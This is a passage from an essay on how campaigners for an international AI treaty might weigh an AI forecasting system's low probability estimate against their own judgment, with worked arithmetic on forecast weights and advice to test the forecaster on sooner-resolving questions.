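Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the forecast gave him an "uh oh" moment but did not make him lose hope. He thought the question was probably not the kind AI forecasters are good at, and noted that AI experts had sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. He also admitted that it looked bad to reject the AI forecasters the first time they really challenged his worldview.

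Alexander's first reason is a good one. The treaty would be unprecedented, so neither system could have built a record of forecasting similar treaties. The forecast might also affect the outcome, since campaigners who believed it might give up.

The argument about AI experts is weaker, because a treaty depends more on politics than on technology. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reports that the technical forecasts in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier essay by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, held up well, but most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. An expert's good judgment about AI progress is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a forecast that a treaty is unlikely.

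The forecasts also don't estimate how much a campaign would raise the chance of a treaty, which is what matters most to a campaigner. A rise from 0.5% to 1.5% might be worth a great deal of money, even though a treaty would remain very unlikely. This is a causal question, and there is much less evidence of how well AI forecasters answer such questions.

Someone who distrusts a forecast can still give it some weight. Suppose a campaigner believes the chance of a treaty is 20%, an AI says 1%, and the campaign is worthwhile only if the chance is above 5%. A weighted average of the two forecasts stays above 5% unless the AI gets more than about 79% of the weight. If the campaign needed a chance above 15%, giving the AI 27% of the weight would be enough to stop it. The campaigner may only need to decide whether the AI deserves enough weight to change the decision, rather than which forecast is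 right.

Choosing that weight before seeing the forecast helps, because people who look for reasons to distrust an AI only when they dislike its answer will gain little from a forecaster that is better than they are. The campaigners can also test the AI on related questions that resolve sooner, such as whether the US and China will begin formal talks on data-centre inspections within six months. If it repeatedly beats their own forecasts on such questions, they should give its treaty forecast more weight, even if they still can't see what they have missed.
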